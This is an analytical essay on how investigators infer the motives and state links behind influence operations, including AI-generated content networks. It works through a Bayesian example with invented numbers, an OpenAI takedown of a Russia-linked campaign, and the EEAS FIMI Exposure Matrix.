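A model's default leaning may influence readers less than the instructions it receives. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters discussed a policy with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, it moved people's views by more than 10 percentage points compared with a model without that instruction. They detected no persuasive effect from the uninstructed model. For persuasive content, it is therefore often more useful to ask what the person giving the instructions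 wanted than which way the model leans by default.

### Why an operation might publish opposite politics

When an operation publishes left-wing and right-wing versions of the same story, as LKM Company's network did, its operator can't sincerely believe both. There are at least four plausible motives.

The operator may promote a single cause with different arguments for different audiences. A site for conservatives might describe aid to Ukraine as a waste of taxpayers' money, while one for left-wing readers describes it as a gift to arms companies. The two would look opposed on a left–right scale, though both argue against the aid. The *4th EEAS Report on Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference Threats* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, describes a similar approach in Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign of fake videos that adapts a few themes, such as hostility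 to Ukraine and distrust of political leaders, to each country it targets.

The operator may instead have several clients with different goals. The EEAS found a network of automated accounts on X that boosted both Overload and Spamouflage, a China-aligned operation. It found no evidence that outside accounts regularly boosted either one, and inferred that different customers can hire the same network. If so, operations boosted by the same accounts may have different goals.

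A third possibility is that the operator wants advertising income and has no political aim. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels in English and Russian that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of a Ukrainian port. Several covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched together to Ukraine, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab thinks this pattern fits an operator testing which conflicts attracted the most viewers.

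DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but couldn't determine whether the channels' owners received any of the advertising money. One channel had more than a billion of the 1.8 billion views. The total also covers each channel's whole lifetime, which goes back to 2007 for the oldest. DFRLab suspects that someone repurposed the older channels in 2025, so some of the views may have nothing to do with AI or the war.

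Finally, the operator may want to deepen a country's divisions. The best-known evidence comes from Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren's *Troll Factories* (2020), which sorts Twitter accounts belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency into five types, including "Right Trolls" and "Left Trolls". The Right Trolls posed as populist supporters of Donald Trump. The Left Trolls wrote mostly about race, and many imitated Black Lives Matter activists. Each type kept to its own role, and Linvill and Warren compare this arrangement to a factory making specialised parts.

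Someone who read only the tweets could have thought they came from two opposing campaigns. Linvill and Warren knew the tweets came from one organisation because Twitter had already identified the accounts.

Even then, the motive wasn't obvious. The accounts on both sides inflamed arguments about race and identity, as an operator who wanted division would do. But the Left Trolls also attacked Hillary Clinton, which would have helped Donald Trump, whom the Right Trolls supported. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2019 that the agency had tried to harm Clinton's chances and help Trump. The same tweets can serve both to divide people and to help a candidate.

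### Weighing the motives

Bayes' rule shows how much a mixture of political slants should change an investigator's beliefs about an operator's motive. The investigator gives each possible motive a starting probability and multiplies it by the chance of seeing that mixture if that were the real motive. The investigator then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

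Suppose an investigator finds an unknown network and considers the four motives equally likely, at 0.25 each. The network publishes stories with opposite slants for different audiences. The investigator judges the probability of this behavior to be 0.2 for an operator with a single cause, 0.8 for one with paying clients, 0.7 for one seeking advertising income, and 0.8 for one seeking to divide people. Multiplying each of these by 0.25 gives four products that add up to 0.625. The product for a single cause is 0.05, so the probability of that motive falls from 0.25 to 0.05 ÷ 0.625, or 0.08.

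The investigator then notices that all the sites take the same side in one conflict. The table shows the result of both steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Motive | Starting probability | Chance of opposite slants | Probability after the first clue | Chance of one-sided coverage of the conflict | Probability after both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cause | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
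| Paying clients | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Advertising | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Division | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The opposite slants make a single cause less likely, but they do almost nothing to distinguish the other three motives because they are about equally likely under each. The one-sided coverage is much more useful because it is three times as likely if the motive is paying clients as if it is division, and six times as likely as if it is advertising. Paying clients are therefore the most likely motive, at about 58 per cent, which leaves a 42 per cent chance that the motive is something else.

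The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change | Single cause | Paying clients | Advertising | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Advertising starts at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 each | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Chance of one-sided coverage with advertising is 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
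| Chance of opposite slants with a single cause is 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All these changes are realistic. Content farms may well outnumber political consultancies, which would justify a higher starting probability for advertising. Content farms can be thoroughly one-sided. Digital Watch's *AI tools enable large-scale monetisation of political misinformation in the UK* (2025) reports that the non-profit Reset Tech found more than 150 YouTube channels whose videos attacked the Labour Party and its leader, Keir Starmer. The channels had nearly 1.2 billion views in 2025, and the report attributes them to opportunists making money from political division. If anger at one party attracts the most viewers, an operator who cares only about money will keep attacking that party.

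The calculation also assumes that the list of motives is complete and that an operator has only one motive. The surveillance company S2T fits none of the four motives, since it probably wanted personas on both sides of Iranian politics to watch people. If the investigator adds "something else" as a fifth motive, gives all five the same starting probability and assigns the new one a 0.5 chance of producing each clue, the probability that the motive is paying clients drops from 0.58 to 0.44.

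Reading more articles from the same network wouldn't settle whether the operator had paying clients, because a hundred more pairs of opposite stories would mostly repeat the first clue. A different kind of evidence could, such as a payment record that was 50 times as likely to exist if the operator had paying clients as if it didn't. Finding that record would raise the probability of paying clients from 0.58 to about 0.99.

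### Evidence outside the text

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The institute calls itself an expert community based in Israel, and its website ranks countries by a "sovereignty index" that is flattering to Russia.

A stance classifier run on the institute's articles would have revealed little about the operation's politics. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes credited to the wrong person. For example, the site attributed an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. The copied articles reflected the political leanings of their real authors, who had nothing to do with the operation. The index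 and the reports on individual countries were better evidence of the operation's politics.

OpenAI's other evidence was of several kinds:

- The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.
- They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia.
- An article on the site called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the "traffic-light coalition", after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is the Russian word for a traffic light. An English or German writer would hardly have chosen it, so the article was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language.
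- One user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Some of these channels shared the institute's posts.

None of these clues would be enough alone. Plenty of people write prompts in Russian or use a VPN, and the unusual phrase suggests only that whoever wrote the article worked in a Slavic language. Together the clues are much stronger evidence, because one innocent group of users would be unlikely to produce all of them. But only OpenAI could see the prompts, so outsiders can check the website and the Telegram channels but not their link to the accounts.

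Other organisations provided some independent support. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former experts from the council, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being the institute's partner. Meta used information from OpenAI to disrupt related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on academic websites. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute rejects the allegations.

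Brandt argues that AI makes such operations harder to trace, partly because it removes the language mistakes that used to expose them. That may be true in general, but this operation left many mistakes in text that ChatGPT hadn't written, and its use of ChatGPT led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

OpenAI says the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it doesn't name a government agency or a client. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

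### How sure an attribution is

Attributing an operation involves several claims that investigators can establish separately, such as which accounts belong together, where the operators are, who they work for and what they want. The EEAS addresses the first by classifying each persistent set of behaviours, tools and accounts as an "Information Manipulation Set". It presumes that one actor is behind each set but treats the actor's identity as a separate question. Operation Overload, for example, is one such set, although the EEAS hasn't attributed it to anyone.

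To assess links to a state, the EEAS uses the four-level FIMI Exposure Matrix, which it introduced in its third threat report. ("FIMI" stands for foreign information manipulation and interference.) The last column gives each level's share of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in the incidents the EEAS recorded in 2025.

| Level | Link to the state | Share of channels |
|---|---|---|
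| Official | The state runs the channel openly | 2.5% |
| State-controlled | The state openly controls the outlet | 7% |
| State-linked | The channel has a link to the state but doesn't disclose it | 4.5% |
| State-aligned | Investigators can't establish a direct link, but the channel acts in line with the state | 86% |

Most of the channels are therefore at the level with the weakest evidence. The EEAS attributed 29 per cent of the year's 540 incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China. It left the other 65 per cent unattributed, although it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese channels in those too. It warns that its monitoring doesn't cover every region or language, so the percentages depend partly on what it monitored.

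The "state-aligned" level needs particular caution because a channel may agree with Moscow at Moscow's direction, for money, or because its owner sincerely holds those views. The EEAS also looks at technical and behavioural signs, such as channels repeatedly taking part in the same incidents. But if investigators classify a channel partly by what it publishes, they can't use that classification as evidence that a state chose its politics.

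The four levels describe the kind of link, but investigators must also say how sure they are of it. American intelligence agencies have a published standard for this, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts must separately state their confidence, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning. An analyst could call something very likely but have only moderate confidence in that judgment because it rests on a single source. Companies often use the same words, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its "very likely" refers to the same range.

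Investigators can also reach different conclusions about the same operation. Recorded Future links CopyCop to Russian military intelligence, while the EEAS, which calls it Storm-1516, lists it as aligned with Russia but not attributed. The two may disagree about the facts, or the EEAS may require more proof before it names a state. The International Burke Institute would probably also count as "state-aligned" on the public evidence, since OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia but not to the Russian state.
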